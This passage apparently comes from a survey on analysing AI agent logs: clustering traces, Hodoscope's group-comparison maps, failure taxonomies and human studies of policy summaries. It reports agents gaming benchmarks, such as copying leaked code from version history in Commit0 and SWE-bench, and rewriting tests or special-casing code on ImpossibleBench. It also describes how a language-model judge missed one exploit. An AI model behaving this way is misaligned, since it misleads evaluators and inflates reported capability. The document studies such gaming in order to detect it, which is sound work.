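The algorithm in *Asking the Right Questions* (2019) avoids checking candidate rule sets one by one. It finds a sequence of actions for which two partial rule sets predict different results, then asks the agent what would happen. If a partial rule set predicts the wrong result, the algorithm discards it and every complete rule set that contains it. Like L*, the method has to choose its own questions, so it cannot run on a log alone. For example, all three of the coding agent's traces begin with a search, so they cannot show whether the agent can edit a file without searching first. A method that can query the agent would ask it to start with an edit.

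## Clustering transcripts and comparing groups of agents

Clustering puts similar pieces of the log together first and names the clusters afterwards, so it can reveal kinds of behavior that nobody thought to define. This helps an analyst with thousands of unfamiliar traces, who may have neither the alphabet that a state machine needs nor the short list of possible choices that a fitted program needs. The analyst can then compare agents to see which kinds of behavior are more common in one group of traces than in others.

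### From raw traces to named groups

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split each trace into units. A unit can be a single tool call with its result, or a whole run.
2. Have a language model summarize each unit without the details of the task.
3. Convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Group nearby embeddings with a clustering algorithm, or place them on a two-dimensional map.
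5. Name the groups, usually by showing a language model some of their members.
6. Have a person read examples and open the log entries behind them.

*TraceDance* (2026) applies these steps to 20,000 sessions, half from Claude Code and half from another agent, OpenClaw. It follows Clio, an earlier system for chat logs, in using a small language model to write one phrase for each session's domain and another for its task type. The k-means algorithm then sorts each set of phrases into 20 clusters, and a stronger model names each cluster. *Taxi* (2026) combines clustering with a database to handle logs at production scale.

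The choice of unit limits what a cluster can describe. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) clusters 126 combinations of agent framework and language model, using 16 features such as which actions occur, when they occur and how errors spread. Each feature is typically a median over hundreds of runs, which makes the profile stable but hides anything an agent does only occasionally.

Without summaries, log entries tend to cluster by task instead of by behavior. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a language model to summarize each action in two lines: what the agent did and why it probably did so. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "read a range of lines from a source file", and the purpose given is to inspect the surrounding logic. The summarizer is guessing at the purpose, and its guess affects where the action appears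 on the map. A dishonest action that is given an innocent motive may therefore appear among innocent ones.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope is a tool for finding misbehavior that nobody has described yet. Its user divides the traces into groups, for example by model or by version of the task. Hodoscope summarizes every action, computes the embeddings and places them on a map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together. For each group g, it then estimates a density f_g(p), which measures how concentrated the group's actions are around a point p. To do this, it centers a small bell curve on each action and averages the curves. With K groups, the density difference is

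Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ f_g′(p)

where the sum covers all the other groups g′. The map shows positive differences in red, where group g is overrepresented, and negative ones in blue. A person can click on any point in a red area to read the summary and the original action.

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It repeatedly adds the action with the highest score,

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) · min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

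where xᵢ is the action's position on the map and the minimum covers all actions j already on the list. The weight w is 1 for the largest positive difference, 0.1 for no difference and 0 for the most negative one. The first action is simply the one with the highest weight. After that, the distance term keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of the same behavior.

Suppose there are three groups, and that the density around one action is 0.50 in the group under review and 0.05 and 0.15 in the others. The difference is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If this is the largest difference on the map, the action goes first on the list. With invented numbers for three more actions, the second choice works out as follows:

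| Action | Density in the group | Average in the others | Difference | Weight | Distance from first choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads old versions of the code | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | | chosen first |
| Reads old versions again | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Writes a debugging script | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Runs the tests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

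The debugging script is the second choice. The repeated look at old code has a much higher weight, but it is so similar to the first choice that reading it would add little.

### A leak in Commit0 and two known exploits

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three collections totaling over 63,000 actions. The new discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent must rewrite it. When they compared 15 models, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's version history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it back.

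The maintainers removed the history and evaluated the models again. The scores of five models fell:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight successes to three, and the other models each solved two fewer tasks. A loss of two tasks could be chance for any one model, but the evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 did worse is strong. Its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

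The other two tests recovered exploits that were already known. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions, and found separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests. This was an easy test of discovery because the two groups differed in exactly the condition that provokes cheating, and two of the three researchers had helped create the benchmark.

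The last collection came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a model that its developers had evaluated on the coding benchmark SWE-bench with outdated software images that exposed future fixes in the version history. In a comparison with four other models, iQuest had a visible cluster of commands that list this history, although they made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions. Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions.

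### How much reading the comparison saves

To measure the savings, Zhong and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for each collection that identifies clear cases of the known problem. They then recorded how far down the reading list the first such case appeared. They repeated this ten times, each time with a random half of the actions and a new map. These are the average positions:

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
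|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The random results are close to the expected values. If M of N actions are problem cases, the first one in a random order appears at position (N + 1)/(M + 1) on average. For MiniMax-M2.5, with 163 cases in 940 actions, this is 941/164, or about 5.7, so Hodoscope had little room to improve. It improved on random order the most on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions were problem cases.

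Comparing groups is the central idea of Hodoscope, but it clearly helped on only one of the three collections, ImpossibleBench. Even there, the average of 62 without a comparison had a standard deviation of 72, so some of the ten repetitions found a case much sooner. On the other two collections, a list that favored the group's own most common kinds of action did almost as well as one based on the comparison. Spreading the list evenly over the map, with no density weighting, was worse than random order on all three.

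The rule for iQuest counts any command that lists or shows the version history, including innocent uses. Zhong and colleagues argue that their rules can only overestimate how much a person has to read, because the person might notice other misbehavior earlier. That argument doesn't hold if the first command the rule counts is innocent.

The measure also assumes that a reader recognizes the problem on sight. On ImpossibleBench and iQuest, the first 20 actions on the list contained only 1.2 and 1.3 problem cases on average, so a reader would often have to recognize the problem from a single example.

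### Why a language-model judge called it routine

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's history commands and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called the command "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, the model immediately flagged the same command.

The judge's first answer was reasonable given the information it had. Programmers often read version histories. This command was a shortcut because the history in the test environment happened to contain the solution, which can't be seen from the command alone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model may also have seen few descriptions of this exploit in training. They tested only one action and one judge, so the result illustrates a blind spot but doesn't measure how common it is. It also suggests that a person who finds such a command third on a reading list could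 overlook it too. In Hodoscope, the cluster around the command gives that person a reason to look further.

Two other tools start from a behavior the user can already name. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, turns a plain-language question into a precise rubric, searches the transcripts for matches and counts them. Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs scanners for predefined issues, such as a misconfigured environment or signs that an agent knows it is being tested. Once someone has discovered a behavior on a map, these tools can measure how common it is across a log.

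People can also add what they learn from the map to a judge's instructions, with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. The AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. For the strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, this judge detected 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The examples may have led it to miss other kinds of cheating.

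### When misbehavior is not distinctive

Hodoscope's comparison depends on misbehavior being more common in some groups than in others. If every model exploits a leak equally often, the densities match and the difference is zero. If only some of the other groups share a behavior, the difference shrinks in proportion to how many do. For example, suppose there are 15 groups, and four of the other 14 show a behavior as often as the group under review while the rest never do. The difference is then 10/14, or 71%, of what it would be if the behavior were unique to that group. If ten of the others share it, the difference falls to 29%.

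When all models exploit a leak on one benchmark, an analyst can sometimes find it by comparing their behavior there with their behavior on another benchmark. But the benchmarks also have different tasks, which produce many harmless differences. A behavior that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster under any comparison.

Many distinctive behaviors are harmless. For example, one model may prefer to debug with print statements and another with a test script. Red areas will also appear on the map even if both groups come from the same agent. Two random samples always differ somewhat, and because each density adds up to 1 over the whole map, a deficit in one place requires an excess elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues describe the colors as a guide for attention, not a statistical test. An analyst could estimate how much red is due to chance by randomly splitting one group's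 runs in half and comparing the halves.

### Whether the groups are stable

Hodoscope lets the reader decide where one cluster ends and another begins. Systems that assign every item to a named group must set those boundaries automatically, and small changes in method can change the result. HDBSCAN, the standard algorithm in the comparison above, requires a minimum cluster size. The best values for the three collections were 128, 256 and 2. Zhong and colleagues found these values using the known answers, but an analyst looking for an unknown problem would have to guess.

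The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same items match in which pairs they put together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a language model cluster the same written feedback on a multi-agent system five times. The average index between runs was 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another, so the groupings matched far better than chance but still changed considerably from run to run.

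Agreement with people can be much lower. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared clusters of error reports from GPT-4o and Gemini with human clusters. The agreement index was 0.63 to 0.83 on synthetic data, but only 0.13 to 0.17 on real data. A clustering method that performs well on synthetic logs may therefore do poorly on real ones.

### Whether the names fit

A cluster's name usually comes from a few typical members. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) summarizes each cluster from the five texts nearest its center, then has a language model check the summary against the same five texts. This check can't detect a summary that is wrong for the rest of the cluster.

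*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows how much the choice of examples matters. A language model saw five sentences and had to find the one that came from a different cluster than the other four. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when the four came from the center of their cluster and 77.4% of the time when they were random members, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

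Asking people whether a name seems appropriate is also a weak test. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people rated machine-written cluster names 4.58 out of 5 on average after seeing up to ten sample posts. But a name can suit every sample and still be too broad, for example "edits a file", which describes both an agent that fixes a bug and one that rewrites the test.

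A more informative test is whether someone who knows the clusters only by name can assign each member to its original cluster. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) has a language model do this with research abstracts and accepts a cluster if the model assigns at least 60% of its abstracts back to it. Up to 40% of the abstracts in an accepted cluster may therefore fit another name better.

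#### Predicting new data

The strictest tests use data that played no part in writing the description. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) clustered differences between two chat models' answers and turned each cluster into a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". For each of 500 new prompts, a judge decided whether the claimed behavior appeared and which model showed it more. Frequency is the share of prompts where the behavior appeared, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the model named in the claim showed it more.

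One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The true accuracy could be lower, since a claim with a true accuracy of 84% would still be right in all 17 cases about 5% of the time. Both numbers are needed because the claim described the most important difference between the models but applied to very few of their answers.

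Another model had learned to assume that its user was female. The method missed this and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues then found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, so the method had no statements of it to cluster.

A description can even pass a held-out test without identifying what changed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used a hidden instruction to give a model one of 36 personas. For each of 35 unrelated topics, another language model described how the altered model's answers differed from the original's. A third model then used each description to judge whether the original or the altered model had written new answers. In every run, at least one description identified the persona,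 and on average 65% of topics produced such a description. These descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.96. Those that missed the persona still scored 0.90, mostly because they captured related but vaguer traits. A high score therefore shows that a description captures a real difference, but that difference may be only a by-product of the change an auditor wants to find.

All three examples involve single answers from chat models. Agent traces are harder to test this way because a description may be true of only one step among hundreds.

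### Shared vocabularies for agent behavior

Results are hard to compare across logs when each log gets its own clusters. One alternative is to use the same taxonomy for every log. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds one from 565 descriptions of behavior in 20 research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, which divide into 46 subactions and 120 narrow categories called leaves. A language model applies the labels to passages in a trace and quotes the text behind each label.

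The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Level | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.69–0.85 |
| 46 subactions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.64–0.80 |
| 120 leaves | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.59–0.76 |

The columns come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. But at the leaf level, models agree with one another far more than people do, possibly only because they make the same mistakes.

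The broad labels are reliable enough to compare agents, at least in the three samples that Gao and colleagues studied. Profiles from separate sets of 25 traces by the same agent were much more alike than profiles of different agents. But one of the agents solved math problems while the other two repaired software, so part of the difference comes from the tasks.

The findings that would interest an auditor tend to depend on the narrow labels. In one failed run, these labels showed that the agent recognized it needed to test its change, noted that it couldn't, and submitted anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

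#### Taxonomies learned from failures

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed list cannot anticipate failures specific to one system. In their method, AdaMAST, a language model reads a system's traces and writes a list of failure codes, each with a name, a definition and the evidence that would support it. Four language models then label new traces with the codes. If their agreement on broad types of failure, measured by average kappa, is below 0.75, the method merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the check. Cemri and colleagues point out that this check shows only that the labels are consistent.

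A separate test of correctness used 117 traces that four software experts had annotated. For three broad areas of failure, a panel of four models agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.682 when using the learned codes, and 0.516 when using the experts' own list of 20 categories. The learned codes' advantage applies to these broad areas. For the 20 individual categories, kappa was about 0.34 even after the models had discussed their answers. The 0.682 also depended on counting an area if any one of the four models reported it. Requiring three of them to agree lowered kappa to 0.307.

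Taxonomies from six domains had little in common. On average, two taxonomies shared only 14% of their combined distinct codes. Overlap rose to 50% when the researchers grouped the codes into general families such as looping or running out of context. Learned codes can therefore describe one system in detail but are a poor basis for comparing it with another.

A taxonomy can also be useful without describing a system correctly. Cemri and colleagues used their codes to pick the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. One agent's success rate was 73.0% with codes learned for those tasks and 74.2% with codes learned from olympiad problems, so most of the benefit evidently came from the selection program and its general measurements, such as the number of errors.

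The failure codes also appear in successful runs, so a list of them can make a working agent look faulty. On tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, the median was three codes for a pass and four for a failure. Requiring a language model to check every code before predicting a run's outcome made its predictions worse, because it found real mistakes in runs that went on to succeed.

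### What clusters leave out

Hodoscope places each action on the map separately, so the map doesn't show the order of actions. A coding agent that edits and then tests gets the same points as one that tests and then edits if their action summaries match, although only the first has tested its change. *Learning from the Test* (2026) keeps the order by comparing whole sequences, stretching them where necessary so that similar parts line up. It applied this method to agents trained by reinforcement learning. For a simulated walking robot, even the loosest of three settings produced hundreds of separate patterns, too many for a person to read. Trace2Chain's Markov chain of clustered steps recovers part of the order.

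Clusters also omit the conditions under which a behavior occurs. A cluster called "submits untested", like the coding agent's Markov chain, doesn't show whether the projects had any tests to run.

Finding the cause of a behavior requires an experiment. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) clustered descriptions of how agents check their work, then varied the instructions and the tools. Instructions in the user's prompt had little effect on how agents checked their work, while the tools the system provided had a strong effect. Someone who saw only the original clusters might have attributed careless checking to the model. In the Commit0 case, the map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was reading the version history, but measuring how much its score depended on that history required removing it.

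## Studies of whether people understand an agent from its summary

Researchers judged most of the models in the previous sections by how well they fit a log or how much they helped another program. Neither measure shows that a person can use the models. For example, when Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published ATLAS, they had planned user studies but not yet run them.

Much of the evidence about human readers comes from explainable reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and lists policy summaries as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. The experiments date mostly from 2018 to 2024. Their agents played arcade games, steered simulated cars or crossed mazes. They had only a handful of possible actions at each step and were far easier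 to describe than a language model with a set of tools.

### Choosing the moments that matter

How useful a policy summary is depends on which scenes it shows. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose those where the agent's decision makes the most difference. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is again the expected reward from taking action a first and then following the policy. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, I(s) equals VIPER's weight.

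Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q is the coding agent's estimated chance of completing its task, in percent:

| Situation | Search | Edit | Test | Submit | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing edited yet | 70 | 65 | 68 | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| Edited but not tested | 60 | 55 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Test passed | 88 | 84 | 89 | 90 | 6 | 1 |

If the summary had room for only one scene, HIGHLIGHTS would select the moment before the first edit, because submitting nothing is certain to fail. That scene is uninformative, since hardly any agent would submit nothing. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when there are many possible actions, the worst may be one that no agent would consider. Some later studies compare the best action with the second-best instead of the worst. In the example, that measure selects the scene with the untested edit, where running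 a test is clearly the best choice.

HIGHLIGHTS shows each chosen state as part of a short clip because a single moment is hard to interpret. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two. This way, a less important but different scene can stay.

### What can replace the agent's values

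Ordinary logs don't contain Q values, and a language model that chooses actions by generating text usually doesn't calculate any. An analyst can estimate them from the outcomes of past runs. Suppose that in 200 runs the agent reached a point where it had made an edit but not tested it. It ran a test in 150 of those runs, and 120 of them succeeded (80%). It submitted immediately in the other 50, and 20 succeeded (40%), so the estimated gap is 40 percentage points. However, if the agent submitted untested work mostly in difficult projects, their difficulty explains part of the gap. The analyst also can't use the log to estimate values for actions the agent never took. With a live agent, the analyst could restore the same state many times and force each action in turn.

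*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) presents another solution, a method that chooses the examples from which a simple program can best predict the agent's other actions. It needs only pairs of states and actions, not values, and a log can supply those pairs if it records enough of what the agent saw.

### Picking the better agent

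Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched five-clip summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play.

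The opening clips misled some people into concluding that the best agent would soon lose, because it took more risks early on. Someone who reads only the beginning of a long trace could make the same mistake.

In another experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. When people compared the two weakest agents, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. They often explained this choice by pointing to a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent. That led them to the right answer, but five clips can't show how often an agent gets caught. Amir and Amir therefore recommend that summaries also convey how common each situation is.

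Separate summaries can also hide the differences between two agents. If both consider the same moments important and act alike in them, their highlights will look the same even if they behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead look for disagreements. Their algorithm lets one agent lead and checks at each step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the other agent takes its own actions for a few steps. The algorithm records the result, returns that agent to the point of disagreement and continues, then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

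To rank the disagreements, the algorithm compares where the two paths end:

importance = |V(end of the leader's path) − V(end of the other path)|

where V adds up both agents' valuations of a state, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value one end state at 0.8 and 0.7 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. If two cars overtake on different sides but end up in the same position, it is zero.

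Seventy-four people tried to pick the better of two agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They did significantly better with disagreement summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS for all three pairs of agents. In one HIGHLIGHTS clip, the best agent jumped back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive. But the disagreement summaries also showed both agents on one screen, while the HIGHLIGHTS summaries were separate videos, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of scenes rather than the display.

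The advantage was less clear when 45 people compared the driving styles of simulated cars. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in only one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

Logs from the two agents are not enough for this method, because they rarely contain exactly the same situation. An analyst who can run both agents could restore a saved session and see what each does next.

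### Identifying an agent's priorities

A scene shows what an agent did but not which reward it was pursuing. Reward decomposition addresses this by giving the agent a separate value for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For a driving agent, the types might be speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. A bar chart shows how much each type contributes to the value of an action.

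Septon, Huber and colleagues tested these charts with 127 people on a driving simulator and 159 on Pac-Man (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Participants saw either scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS or random scenes, with or without the charts. They judged which of two rewards the agent favored, or whether it was indifferent. The charts improved accuracy in both environments, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Overall, HIGHLIGHTS with charts did no better than random scenes with charts.

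The combination seemed more useful when an agent's priorities were close. These are the shares of correct answers to two difficult questions:

| What participants saw | Driving: speed over changing lanes | Pac-Man: eating ghosts over eating pills |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with charts | 55% | 31% |
| Random scenes with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes only | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes only | 18% | 12% |

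Guessing evenly among the three possible answers would give 33%, so none of the groups beat chance on the Pac-Man question.

The charts had an advantage in this experiment because they showed almost exactly what participants had to work out. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the charts too well. The method also requires developers to separate the rewards before they train the agent. A language-model agent's log has no equivalent of these separate rewards. Its written reasoning may mention priorities, but it is uncertain how closely that reasoning matches what determined the action.

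### Predicting what the agent will do

Lage and colleagues directly tested people's predictions of an agent's behavior, starting from the idea that people can generalize from examples in different ways. For example, if a summary shows a coding agent deleting a test that failed, a reader who generalizes by similarity expects it to delete other failing tests. Another reader may infer that the agent's goal is to get a passing result by any means, and expect it to write code that recognizes the test and returns the right answer.

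If M is a model of how the reader generalizes, the best summary T with k examples is the one that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's real policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that the reader reconstructs from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two are. Lage and colleagues built one simulated reader that predicts by similarity and another that infers the agent's rewards and plans accordingly. On the questions that they later gave to people, the simulated readers were right 67–100% of the time with a summary designed for their own way of generalizing, and 11–33% of the time with one designed for the other.

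The results with 147 people were much less clear. Each person saw one summary and predicted nine actions in new situations. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where the agent chose among four treatments based on six measurements, 78% of participants described predicting by similarity. Accuracy was 45% with the summary designed for similarity and 33% with the one designed for inferring rewards, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a maze of colored tiles, accuracy was 38% and 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. Maze participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, but the summary designed for that approach didn't help them more than the other one.

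The study therefore supports matching a summary to its reader in only one of the two environments. No group saw randomly chosen examples, so the study can't show whether careful selection improves people's predictions.

People got 45% right with the HIV summary designed for similarity, while the simulated reader got 67%. Some people compared the shapes of the bar graphs, and some in the maze relied on the agent's position although the instructions said that only tile colors mattered. A language model's high accuracy when predicting from a state machine, such as GPT-4.1-mini's in Cho and colleagues' study, may likewise overstate how much a person would learn from it.

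#### Complete or contrastive descriptions

An analyst could describe a new version of an agent in full or describe only its differences from the old one. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared the two approaches using decision trees for an agent in a maze. In the contrastive version, participants first memorized the rule of a player called Alice: move up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Some branches of the new agent's tree ended in "same as Alice" instead of an action.

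Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten. When the contrastive tree was large, participants predicted the agent's action faster with the complete tree, whether the complete tree was small or large. When both were small, they found the complete tree easier, but their speed did not differ significantly. A small contrastive tree was no better than a large complete one on any measure. Nearly everyone remembered Alice's rule when tested, so forgetting it doesn't explain these results, but applying it may have taken extra effort.

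This result is consistent with the success of disagreement summaries because the tasks differed. People in the Frogger study watched two unfamiliar agents side by side and picked the better one, while people in the maze study had to combine a policy they remembered with a new description to predict a single action.

Accuracy in the maze was between 72% and 92%, which suggests that people can use an exact decision tree with up to ten endpoints. However, Narayanan and colleagues excluded the 36 of 87 recruits who had failed the practice questions twice. The trees also matched the agent in at least 99% of sampled states, which a tree learned from a real log may not do.

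### Checking behavior against formal rules

An auditor often wants to know whether a set of rules excludes every unsafe run, which is harder than predicting one action. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about what happens when. In this notation, G means "always" and F means "eventually", within a stated period. For the coding agent,

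F₍₀,₄₀₎(test) ∧ F₍₀,₄₀₎(submit)

means that the agent both runs a test and submits within its first 40 steps. A reader might approve this rule after imagining a normal run. But the run "search, test, edit, submit" also satisfies it, and its final edit is untested.

Sixty-two people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, they had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow the rules. They got 45% right on average. "Every plan would win" was the correct answer for half of the cases in the pool, so someone who always chose it would have scored about 50%.

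People were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, which is the most dangerous kind of error for an audit. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all possible plans.

Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy. The length and nesting of the rules also made no significant difference, so size measures such as Halstead effort are a doubtful substitute for testing the rules on readers. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim with human participants.

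Practice may not be enough to solve the problem. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) compared people taught through active learning, a standard teaching method, with people who also got feedback and people who got neither. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly among the three groups.

It may work better for a model checker to search all the paths and show a person any suspicious-looking runs. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting example runs alongside the rules. They also reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants judged whether a particular run obeyed a rule. Those participants were more accurate than the ones in Siu and colleagues' study, but they had training in temporal logic and chose between two possible answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

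### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

In several of these studies, people also reported how confident or satisfied they were, and their answers were a poor guide to accuracy. In the second experiment by Amir and Amir, people chose the better Pac-Man agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it left out. Disagreement summaries greatly improved choices in Frogger without significantly changing confidence or satisfaction.

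People can also be confident without being accurate. In the capture-the-flag study, people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better than others, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants also preferred the English version of the rules, although it did not improve their accuracy. Measuring only preference would have favored the English version, and measuring only confidence would have missed the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips in the second Pac-Man experiment. Helpfulness ratings reflected that advantage better, since people tended to find HIGHLIGHTS more helpful than random clips, but the preference was significant only for summaries of the best agent.

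A more direct test compares people's predictions on held-out runs with and without the summary. Jha and colleagues had people predict the behavior of scripted agents from raw traces alone, a setup that could serve as the no-summary condition. Participants watched three complete runs and then the first 19 steps of another, and predicted what came next. For an audit, the held-out runs should include misbehavior. Otherwise, a reader can score well by expecting every run to be normal.

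### Reading the traces of language-model agents

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested eight people on traces of a language-model agent running on Qwen3.5-27B. In each trace, the agent either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants answered questions about the agent's activities, use of time, output files, commands and errors. Each used AgentGUI for one trace and the agent's standard dashboard for another.

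AgentGUI presents the trace as a timeline that visually separates reasoning, tool calls and results. Participants using it averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also reported less mental effort and frustration, so in this case their self-reports agreed with their performance. Zhao and colleagues caution that the group was small and fairly homogeneous, and one very low score contributed to the dashboard's lower accuracy. The questions tested whether people could find facts in a completed run, so someone could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to predict what the agent would do on a new task.

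A language model can summarize the trace in prose, which is easier to read than a diagram or a formula. But Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that plausible explanations in natural language can increase trust without reflecting how the agent made its decisions. A summary of a log carries a similar risk if the language model guesses at motives or leaves out the one unusual step.

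AgentGUI includes a language model that writes such reports. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the agent's files, and judges whether the agent met each criterion. In a test with 15 required files, the completion rate of a small agent with 4 billion parameters rose from 44% to 78% after it received the report. The experiment had no control group that got another chance to continue without the report, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The report was also read by the agent itself, and the eight human participants did not have to judge or use the reports.

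## What has been found in the logs of deployed agents

In most studies so far, researchers chose the tasks and often knew which runs had succeeded or misbehaved. When an agent is deployed, its users choose the tasks, and there is rarely a record of the right answer. The companies that run these agents hold nearly all the logs. The value of a finding therefore depends heavily on who examined the logs, how much of them they saw, and what they could check the finding against.

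### Clio and the conversations of Claude users

This line of work began with Clio, a system Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without having people read them. A language model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio then clusters the answers in much the same way as the systems described earlier, names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

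Clio protects privacy in four steps:

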